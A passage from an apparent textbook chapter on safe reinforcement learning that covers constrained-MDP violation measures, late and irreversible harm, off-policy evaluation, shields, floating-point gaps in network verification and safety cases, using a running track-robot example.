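Engineers who agree on the states, actions and time step still have to decide how to count success and harm. For example, they have to decide whether a cautious episode can offset an unsafe one, and how much a late failure matters. The same behaviour can score perfectly or very badly depending on these decisions.

### Violations that cancel

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with one or more costs in addition to the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each cost. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value among those that stay within the limits.

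Suppose the track robot works in episodes and its arm can swing out over a walkway. Each step the arm spends there has a cost of 1, and the engineers allow an expected cost of 2 per episode. When the robot works fast, it delivers six parts per episode and its arm spends three steps over the walkway. When it works carefully, it delivers four parts and its arm spends one step there.

Suppose a learner works fast in odd-numbered episodes and carefully in even-numbered ones, so its cost alternates between 1 above the limit and 1 below it. Over 1,000 episodes, the *net violation* is 500 − 500 = 0. The *positive violation*, which counts only the episodes above the limit, is 500. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) defined both sums, which later papers call weak and strong. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*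 (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same alternating pattern to show that a low net violation guarantees little.

Regret can also cancel across episodes. If these are the robot's only two ways of working, the best policy within the limit chooses between them by a coin toss before each episode, which gives five parts and a cost of 2 on average. In a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary one, the best policy may have to be random. Each fast episode yields one part more than this policy's average, and each careful episode yields one fewer. The alternating learner therefore has zero net regret as well as zero net violation, although it breaks the limit in half of its episodes.

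### Why learners oscillate

*Lagrangian* methods, the most practical algorithms, tend to produce this pattern. They multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and look for a policy that does well on the difference. They raise the weight after an episode whose cost is above the limit and lower it after one whose cost is below.

Suppose the penalty weight is 0.9. Fast work is then worth 6 − 3 × 0.9 = 3.3 and careful work 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, so the robot works fast and exceeds the limit. If the weight rises to 1.1, fast work is worth 2.7 and careful work 2.9. The robot then works carefully, the weight drops back to 0.9, and the cycle can repeat forever. On average the robot does as well as the best policy, but it doesn't use that policy in any episode.

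Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode, and their positive violation grows only as √K over K episodes. The other two are Lagrangian, and the analysis could bound only their net violation. Whether a Lagrangian method could do better was left open. The question matters because solving a linear program takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and most deep-learning methods for constrained problems are Lagrangian.

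In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a Lagrangian method with positive violation of order √K. The method needs to be given a policy that stays strictly below the limit, which it repeats for a while before exploring, and it has to solve a planning problem in every episode. *Primal-dual* methods need less computation because they only adjust the current policy slightly each time the weight on the constraint changes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) proved the first sublinear bound on positive violation for a primal-dual method in an unknown problem.

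They damp the oscillation by adding a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the policy shift gradually as the penalty weight changes, and by shrinking the penalty weight a little at every update. These changes leave a small bias. In the robot example, if both have a strength of 0.05 and the penalty weight moves in small enough steps, the robot ends up exceeding the limit by about 0.05 steps per episode. Reducing the bias requires weaker damping, which slows convergence.

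The resulting bound was K^0.93. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) lowered the exponent to 6/7 in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reached √K in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) proved a near-constant bound on the positive violation in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

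| Work | Method | Positive violation | Regret | Positive violation after a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | Linear program | √K | √K | 1,000 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Prices, known safe policy | √K | √K | 1,000 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Prices, primal-dual | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | 380,000 |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | Prices, primal-dual | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | 139,000 |
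| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Prices, primal-dual | √K | √K | 1,000 |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Prices, primal-dual, safety margin | Near-constant | K^(5/6) | Near-constant |

A sublinear bound can therefore be a very weak guarantee in practice. A bound of K^0.93 guarantees an average violation per episode below 0.01 only after about 4 × 10²⁸ episodes, whereas a bound of √K guarantees it after 10,000. In simulations of a small random problem, Müller and colleagues' damped method settled down while the ordinary one kept breaking the limit. But they chose its settings by experiment, because those in the proof would have needed a great many episodes to show a benefit.

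Zuo and colleagues have the learner aim below the limit by a margin that shrinks as it gathers data. Controlling the net violation only requires the margins to outweigh the errors in total, while controlling the positive violation requires the margin to match the error in each episode. This caution reduces reward, which is why their regret bound after a million episodes is 100,000 and not 1,000.

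None of the price-based methods in the table guarantees safety in every episode. As Müller and colleagues explain, without extra information, a learner in an unknown problem can't tell that an action is unsafe until it tries it. Methods that avoid all violations typically start from a policy already known to be strictly safe. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) points out that researchers use "hard constraints" to mean no violation in any episode, a constant total violation, or a total violation that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, those totals could be 0, 5 and 100.

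### What the positive sum leaves out

Positive violation compares each policy's *expected* cost with the limit. The policy that tosses a coin before each episode has an expected cost of exactly 2, so its positive violation is zero, even though the arm spends three steps over the walkway in about 500 of 1,000 episodes. Under the alternating learner, the arm does the same in exactly 500 episodes, so someone on the walkway is exposed almost equally often, but the positive violation is 500.

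Expectations are used because, as Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) note in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, even the best policy's total would grow linearly if the violations that actually occur were counted. An engineer who needs a limit on every run therefore has to write a different constraint, and may have to accept a lower reward.

Harm can also cancel out within an episode if safe steps have negative costs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) prevents this by adding up only the positive violations across steps.

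Engineers usually deploy one policy, and a good total over training doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. If they stop training the oscillating robot after an odd-numbered episode, for example, they could get the careful policy, and one episode later the fast one. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for the last policy, including in problems with too many states for a table. In the tabular case, the number of episodes needed for an error of ε grows as ε⁻⁶, down from ε⁻¹⁴ in the earlier analysis. For ε = 0.1, that is 10⁶ episodes instead of 10¹⁴, ignoring constants. A guarantee for the last policy doesn't by itself limit the harm done during training.

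### When the constraints change

The results so far assume that costs come from a fixed distribution. For costs that can change arbitrarily (*adversarial* constraints), Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, even when violations can cancel.

A variant of the robot example shows why. In the first 500 of 1,000 episodes, fast work exceeds the limit by 1 and careful work meets it exactly. In the last 500, either nothing changes, or the walkway closes and fast work is 1 below the limit. If the walkway closes, working fast throughout delivers 6,000 parts and counts as permitted, because its net violation is zero. If nothing changes, only careful work is permitted.

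During the first half, the learner can't tell which case it is in. Every careful episode adds two parts of regret if the walkway later closes, and every fast one adds a violation of 1 if it doesn't. The learner therefore risks a regret of at least 500 parts or a violation of at least 250, whatever it does. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless prove bounds of order √K on both regret and positive violation under adversarial constraints. The results don't contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues compare the learner only with competitors that respect the limit in *every* episode, so working fast throughout no longer qualifies. If the walkway closes, a learner that always works carefully has a regret of 2,000 parts by Mannor and colleagues' definition and zero by Zhu and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues also let the learner see the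 full cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it didn't take.

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, weaken the comparison in another way. Under adversarial constraints, they bound only the net violation, and they measure regret against a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward available without constraints. Here ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraints in its worst situation. The fraction can't exceed a half, and with ρ = 0.25 the learner only has to match a fifth of that reward.

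For slot-machine problems, the 2026 paper by Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues keeps the full comparison, but its guarantee weakens as the constraints change more. If the learner sees the outcome of every action, regret and positive violation are of order √T + C over T rounds, where C measures the total change in the constraints. For 10,000 rounds and C = 50, √T + C is 150. If the constraints keep changing throughout, C can grow in proportion to T, which makes the bound useless.

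### Harm that comes late

Most of the theorems above weight every step of an episode equally and exclude anything after the last one. Discounting makes harm count less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 100 is weighted by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Even a penalty of 10,000 points at that step lowers the discounted total by only about 0.27 points, less than one immediate delivery adds.

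*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty has to be. Suppose that in a deterministic system, failure follows within H* steps once it has become unavoidable, and the robot then receives −C at every step forever. A reckless robot earns at most r_max per step before it fails, while a safe one earns at least r_min per step forever. Comparing their discounted totals shows that the best policy is safe if

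C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty C has to exceed 1.9 if failure follows within 10 steps, but about 37,600 if it can take 100. With γ = 0.99, a C of 1.8 is enough even for 100 steps. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds a similar dependence on discounting and time to failure in continuous time. If a controller can postpone an inevitable crash for longer, C has to be larger, because the crash is discounted more when the robot makes the fatal mistake.

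Discounting can distort an explicit limit as well. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) limits dangerous actions to 10% of steps, then converts this into a limit on their discounted total, 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous actions occur evenly over time. A robot that acts safely for 230 steps and dangerously at every step afterwards has a discounted total of 9.9 and satisfies the limit, whereas one that takes 11 dangerous actions at the start and none afterwards has a total of 10.5 and breaks it.

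### Irreversible mistakes

The track robot can't get back onto the track once it falls to the floor, so its environment has infinite diameter, and any regret bound that grows with the diameter guarantees nothing. Episodic bounds hold only if someone puts the robot back on the track before each episode.

A better algorithm can't solve this alone. Suppose a learner has to press one of two buttons. One gives 1 point per step forever, the other ends the run, and the learner can't tell them apart. Whatever strategy it uses, there is an arrangement of the buttons in which it picks the wrong one with probability at least one half, so its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2. To do better, it needs outside help, such as a monitor that blocks the wrong button or someone it can ask.

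In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also change how success is counted. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the *product* of the payoffs, which is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the risks over T = 10,000 rounds add up to 100. This total is √T, which is excellent by the usual standard, and the average risk is only 1%. But the probability of surviving all the rounds is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero.

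The learner can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation, and it never observes the payoffs. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general, a learner that asks less and less often can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor always avoids catastrophe. They also prove that both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero if the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and that would be learnable in an ordinary problem without catastrophes.

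Regret here compares the learner with the mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the theorem guarantees the learner a chance close to 60%.

Both results also assume *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. The usefulness of this assumption depends on how the engineers describe a situation. Suppose position 49 is the last one on the track. The mentor might recommend driving forward at position 48, but the same advice at position 49 would send the robot onto the floor. If the input is just the position number, L has to be at least 1, and the assumption then allows a 100% risk when the learner uses advice from a neighbouring position. The learner needs features that put the edge far from the rest of the track.

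*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states, and proves that both regret and the number of questions grow sublinearly in the time horizon T. If the mentor earns reward steadily, an early catastrophe adds regret proportional to T, so expected regret can be sublinear only if the probability of an early catastrophe goes to zero as T grows.

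In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study learners without a mentor. They prove that a learner that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", where the achievable reward approaches the maximum.

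The argument uses a second environment that looks exactly like the true one until the learner presses a certain button, and then gives the maximum reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal in both environments, the learner has to keep trying to press the button for as long as it can. If the button destroys the learner in the true environment, the learner must eventually either press it or lose the ability to press it.

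One proposed learner lets a mentor take over with a probability that depends on how much the learner expects to learn. In the limit, the learner does at least as well as the mentor. It starts with a *prior*, a set of weights on possible environments and mentor policies, and the guarantee holds only if the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Plaut and colleagues avoid a prior because updating one is often infeasible in complex environments.

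### The choice of reference language

The choice of prior can determine how useful an optimality theorem is. Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run, considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Its prior gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. This length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of *universal Turing machine*.

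The choice of universal language matters little for pure prediction. A program of fixed length can translate one universal language into another, so the bound on the total prediction error changes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect of this choice has no such limit for an agent that acts.

For any computable policy, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. Suppose the policy makes the track robot deliver one part every 20 steps and otherwise waste time. In some universal language, the corresponding environment has such a short program that it gets 99% of the weight. With γ = 0.9, deviating is then worth at most 1% of 10 points, or 0.1 points. Following the policy is always worth at least 0.15 points, so AIXI follows it. As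 long as it does, this environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so the environment's weight stays at 99%.

The lazy robot is still optimal in the theorem's sense, because AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward under its prior. Other measures of optimality don't rule it out either. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. A score that averages performance over environments needs weights, and those weights also depend on the choice of language.

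Choosing a familiar language is reasonable in practice, because in most of them the threatening environment would need a long program and so get a tiny weight. But researchers have no agreed definition of a natural language, and a theorem that holds for every universal language also holds for the bad ones. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of language.

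Engineers could also give the agent a record in which someone deviates from the lazy policy and nothing bad happens, which would refute the threat in the example. But another language can favour a threat that begins only after the record ends.

A third option is to make the agent explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, so that it eventually overcomes a bad prior in any language. But by Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated in an environment with traps.

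## Checking the model in the proof against the deployed system

A guarantee covers a deployed system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem's proof can't establish that. Engineers can prove some assumptions from the system's design, such as that a controller only sends commands from a fixed list. They can test others on data, and they have to accept the rest without proof or testing. The share of assumptions in each group differs among estimating a new policy's value from old records, blocking unsafe actions while a system runs, and verifying a neural network.

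### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Before releasing a new policy, engineers often want to estimate its value from data that an older policy produced. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and it avoids trying an unproven policy on patients or machinery.

*Importance weighting* corrects for the difference between the two policies, as it does when a language model learns from answers that a slightly different model generated. To weight a run, we again divide the new policy's probability of each action by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios together. The weighted average of the logged rewards estimates the new policy's value. This estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy.

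Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step, and the new one chooses the first action 65.8% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.316 for the first action and 0.684 for the second. Under the old policy, this ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1.1. A run's weight is the product of its ratios, so over 100 steps the squared weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of runs by this figure. A million logged runs are worth about 72 runs of the new policy, and 10,000 are worth less than one.

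Early rewards are easier to estimate, because a reward at step 20 needs only the first 20 ratios, whose product has an average square of 6.7. Discounting also helps by shrinking the late rewards, which have the largest weights. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) gives a formula for the smallest achievable error in endless runs. In this example, each step's contribution to the squared error is 1.1γ² times the previous step's. That factor is 0.89 for γ = 0.9, which makes the total finite, and 1.08 for γ = 0.99, which makes it infinite if the outcome of each step remains random. Engineers can therefore make a feasible evaluation infeasible by splitting each second into ten steps, if both policies choose again at each step.

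### What the Markov assumption buys

Kallus and Uehara compare three sets of assumptions about the process that produced the data. For the last column of the table, I assume that the old policy has produced 1,000 runs of 100 steps and that the two policies visit states and actions with frequencies whose squared ratio averages 2.

| Assumption | Smallest squared error for N runs of T steps | Effective sample in the example |
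|---|---|---|
| The whole history can matter, and the rules can change over time | Order 1/N | 0.07 runs at step 100 |
| Only the current state and action matter, but the rules can change | Order 1/N | 500 runs at step 100 |
| Only the current state and action matter, and the rules stay fixed | Order 1/(NT) | 50,000 steps |

The Markov property removes the product of ratios because how a run reached the current state doesn't affect what happens next. The engineer can instead weight a reward by how much more often the new policy reaches that state and action at that step than the old policy does. In a companion paper, *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Kallus and Uehara prove that the smallest achievable squared error grows only polynomially with the number of steps if the Markov property holds, but generally exponentially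 if it doesn't.

If the rules are fixed, the engineer can also pool data from different steps. Pooling over T steps divides the squared error by up to T, so with 100 steps the confidence interval can become ten times narrower. Even one long run can be enough, but only if the effect of the starting state gradually fades and the old policy visits every part of the state space that the new one uses.

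The extra precision comes from the assumptions, because the data are the same in all three rows. A method that has to work for non-Markov processes has the larger error bound even if the process is Markov. Treating the whole history as the state makes any process Markov, but as Kallus and Uehara note, the ratio of visit frequencies then equals the product of ratios.

A false Markov assumption can make an estimate precise but wrong. Suppose the track robot's log contains only its position, and under the old policy the robot carried a part on half of its visits to the bin. The average reward for opening the gripper there was 0.5. Under a new policy that makes the robot always arrive with a part, the reward would be 1 per visit, but an estimate based on position alone would still be 0.5. More data would only narrow the interval around that wrong value. Weighting by the full product of ratios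 would avoid this bias but make the estimate much noisier.

Kallus and Uehara's estimators combine weights with estimates of the action values, and they converge to the right answer if either component does. This protects against a badly fitted component, but not against a state that leaves out the gripper.

### Testing the assumptions on logged data

If the old policy's code records its action probabilities, the engineer can prove one of the requirements, that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. The Markov property and the stability of the rules are facts about the environment, so the engineer needs statistical tests to check them.

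*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of the Markov assumption. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a second works backwards to predict the previous state and action. If the process is Markov, the two models' errors are unrelated, so correlated errors indicate that the current state is missing relevant information from the past. The engineer can add one more step of history to the state and repeat the test until it no longer rejects the Markov assumption.

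Shi and colleagues applied this test to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. They divided the data into hourly steps, with blood glucose, food and exercise as the state and insulin as the action. The test rejected one, two and three hours of history as sufficient, with p-values of 0.001 or less. At four hours the p-value was 0.068, so they used four. A policy learned from four hours of history had an estimated value of −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. Both values are off-policy estimates, since no patient followed either policy.

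A p-value of 0.068 does not prove that four hours of history are enough. At a threshold of 10% instead of the 1% used, the test would have rejected four hours as well. The test also assumes, among other things, that the old policy was fixed and depended only on the current state, and that both prediction models are accurate enough. If an important variable is never recorded, even the full recorded history may not be enough.

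More convenient diagnostics can miss violations of the Markov assumption. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1 that measures how much past observations improve predictions. Mysore tested it on 16 combinations of simulated task and learning algorithm by adding noise that carried over from step to step. As the noise became more persistent, the score rose significantly in seven combinations but fell in eight. In tasks with few variables, the first stage of the method absorbed the pattern that the second stage was supposed to detect. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the observations are Markov, although a high score can still be useful. In one task with hidden variables, it led to a policy that used past observations and recovered the lost performance.

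Checking whether the rules stay fixed requires a separate test. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the optimal action values change over time and looks for the most recent change. The paper uses data from a study that sent medical interns phone prompts to encourage physical activity. Interns may stop responding as they get used to the prompts. In some medical specialties, learning only from the data after the last detected change raised the estimated step count by about 100 per person per day.

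This test helps an engineer who wants to learn the best policy, but it doesn't fully justify the last row of the table. The environment could change the value of the policy under evaluation without changing the optimal action values. Li and colleagues leave a direct test of the transitions and rewards to future work.

None of these tests covers what happens after release. The engineer still has to assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did in the log, and that the tests had enough data in the states the new policy will visit most.

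### Shields

A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions while a system runs. It may give the learned policy a list of permitted actions, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute a shield from a model of the environment and a list of unsafe states. The policy can be a neural network that nobody has analysed, because the guarantee depends only on the shield.

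For an absolute guarantee, the model treats the environment as an opponent that always does the worst thing possible. The computation starts by marking the unsafe states. In each round, it then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, whatever the policy does. It stops when a round marks nothing new. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

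Suppose the track robot has speeds from 0 to 3, and at each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves forward by a number of positions equal to its new speed. Position 49 is the last one on the track. The first round marks position 49 at speed 2 and positions 48 and 49 at speed 3, because the robot goes over the edge even if it brakes. The second round marks position 47 at speed 3, because braking there takes the robot to position 49 at speed 2. The third round marks no new states. If the model is correct and the robot starts in an unmarked state, the shield provably keeps it on the track forever, including during training.

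If the engineers had modelled only the position and assumed that the robot moves one position at a time, the shield would block nothing until position 49. A real robot that reached position 47 at speed 3 could no longer be kept safe. The proof would be correct, but only for a robot that moves one position at a time. Könighofer and colleagues recommend dropping features that are irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature, because this makes the computation much smaller, but someone then has to establish that those features really are irrelevant.

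The time step also matters. At position 46 and speed 3, the shield permits only braking, and the robot comes to rest at position 49. If the brake command takes effect one step late, the robot is at position 49 with speed 3 and can no longer avoid falling. A discrete-time model also checks for unsafe states only at the end of each step. If the robot's arm swings over a walkway and back within one step, the check misses the violation.

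#### Shields that allow some risk

Often no action is safe against every possible failure of a motor or a sensor. The engineers then have to add probabilities to the model and choose a number of steps h and a tolerance ε. The shield permits an action if later actions can be chosen so that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of that action is at most ε.

This does not limit the risk of a whole run to ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, a shortcut has a 10% chance of a crash each time the robot takes it, and all other actions are safe. The shield permits the shortcut at every step, because the robot could act safely afterwards. A robot that takes it four times in a row crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues describe this weakness and accept it, because shields that track past risks tend to be too restrictive and hard to compute.

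The number h counts steps, so the time it covers depends on how long each step lasts. With h = 20, the shield looks 20 seconds ahead if the controller acts once a second, but only 2 seconds ahead if it acts ten times a second. The faster controller also has ten times as many chances in the same period to take a risk that the shield permits.

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a simulated drone that delivers a package on a grid. In one task, wind can blow the drone off course, and they used h = 20. With a tolerance of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a tolerance of zero. The zero tolerance forced it to take a long detour. Researchers have only recently begun to use shields in robotics and autonomous driving.

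#### Testing the shield's model

Engineers can test the model while the system runs by comparing the transitions they observe with those the model allows. A single transition outside the allowed set refutes a worst-case model. If 3,000 independent transitions all fall inside the set, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would fall outside it. A robot that moves once a second makes 3,000 transitions in 50 minutes, so even after this result it could still make three transitions outside the set in the next 50 minutes. Testing a probabilistic model takes more data, because engineers have to compare observed frequencies with the model's probabilities rather than look for a single exception.

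A good record also gives little evidence about situations that the shield has kept the robot out of, such as driving fast near the edge, so there the engineers have to rely on their understanding of the physics. A shield can't make up for a wrong reading of the state, for instance when the camera software classifies a person as a shadow. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), lists as a research question whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown.

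### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The model in the proof can differ from the deployed system even in neural-network verification, where every parameter of the network is known. A typical result is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Most verifiers prove this for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed program uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after almost every operation.

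Rounding usually changes little, but it can change a result completely. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations can also matter. With one method of rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs around which a verifier had declared a network robust, although the program that ran the network gave different answers within the stated distance. They concluded that a verifier has to account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations, and that adjusting the verifier's settings is not enough.

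#### How sound verifiers handle rounding

*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. As *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains, the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true result lies between them. With three digits, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Rounding this way makes the verifier's own calculation reliable, but the verifier also has to bound the rounding errors in the network's calculations.

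*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds a bound on rounding error to a fast robustness check. The ordinary check calculates an upper limit, L, on how quickly the gap between the best and second-best scores can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 2, L is 5 and the input can move by at most 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change. Murray also calculates how far rounding could move the scores for any input within that distance. If this is less than the remaining 0.5, the certificate holds for the floating-point program too.

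The share of certificates lost to the extra check depends on the task and the number format. For a classifier of handwritten digits in 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test images with a certificate fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. For a classifier of small photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.0%. With the same network and proof technique, no certificates were lost in 64-bit arithmetic, and no images could be certified in 16-bit arithmetic.

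In practice, the gap matters more if someone has tampered with the network. Murray searched for false certificates on ordinary test images at the usual distances and found none for three normally trained networks. After he altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false, although the networks were almost as accurate as before. The exact-arithmetic check could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals. An engineer therefore can't rely on an exact-arithmetic certificate for a network received from a stranger, though rounding may pose little risk if the engineer trained the network.

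#### The environment in which the network runs

Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the network computed in exact arithmetic, however carefully, is the wrong goal. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input. They built networks that behave normally in most environments but differently in a particular one, and every verifier they tested failed to bound their behaviour correctly. A certificate therefore has to specify the number format and the permitted orders of operations, and engineers have to ensure that the deployed system keeps to them. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of digits after the point, has bounded rounding errors and is a promising alternative to floating point.

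Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without added models of the mathematical functions that the programs call, the verifier with the most correct answers solved 371 tasks and gave 121 wrong answers, all of them false alarms. Another made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. A third declared ten incorrect programs correct. Checking the program, which is closer to the deployed system, removes the assumption that it behaves like the mathematical network, but current tools often give no answer.

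The verifier is also a program, so its code can also differ from the model in its proof. Murray proved his theorems in Rocq, a system that checks proofs by computer, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without such a proof. He tested it instead, and it reproduced the outputs of an earlier, formally verified certifier and rejected every certificate he knew to be false. The theorems also assume standard rounding rules, which some widely used software breaks by replacing extremely small numbers with zero.

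*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a verifier for control systems that treats the stored parameters as exact numbers, rounds every bound outwards, and counts an overflow as a failed verification. The documentation lists the rounding rules the guarantee relies on, and the accompanying tests check whether the computer follows them.

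## Using a guarantee as evidence in a safety case

Once engineers know which of a theorem's assumptions they can prove, test or only accept, they still have to explain how the theorem supports the claim that their system is safe. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

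### Where a theorem fits

A safety case begins with a claim about a whole system in its setting, for instance that the track robot is acceptably safe to run in a particular workshop. Its writers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or an expert analysis of possible failures.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments that connect these levels. A *decomposition* splits a claim into several. A *substitution* replaces a claim with one that is easier to support, and must be justified by explaining why the new claim captures what mattered in the old one. At the bottom, an argument explains why the evidence is good enough for the claim directly above it. The safety case also lists *defeaters*, possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

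A learning guarantee is evidence about a mathematical problem, so a safety case must first translate its claim about the real system into a claim about that problem. For example, "the robot will deliver parts almost as fast as it can" becomes "the learner's policy is within ε of the best policy in this MDP". The safety case should explain the choice of states, actions, time step and reward as part of this translation. Someone who doubts that the guarantee is relevant should examine those choices before the proof.

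Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They also object that most safety cases for advanced AI examine only the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Safety engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". Starting the safety case early also has a practical benefit for learning systems, because engineers can change the state or the time step more easily before training than after.

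### A vehicle that passes most of its tests

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, give a procedure for building such a case. They call it AMLAS-RL, because it adapts AMLAS, an existing method for systems that learn from labelled data. It has six stages:

1. Set the safety requirements for the learned component.
2. Translate them into terms that the engineers can implement.
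3. Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a separate verification plan that the developers don't see.
4. Design the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests.
5. Have an independent team carry out the verification plan.
6. Test the policy inside the larger system and keep a log of its errors.

A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. Most of the formalization happens in stages 2 to 4, and a theorem could serve as evidence in stages 4 and 5.

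The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in unsafe zones. The table compares the results with these requirements.

| | Requirement | 1,000 internal trials | 500 independent trials | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
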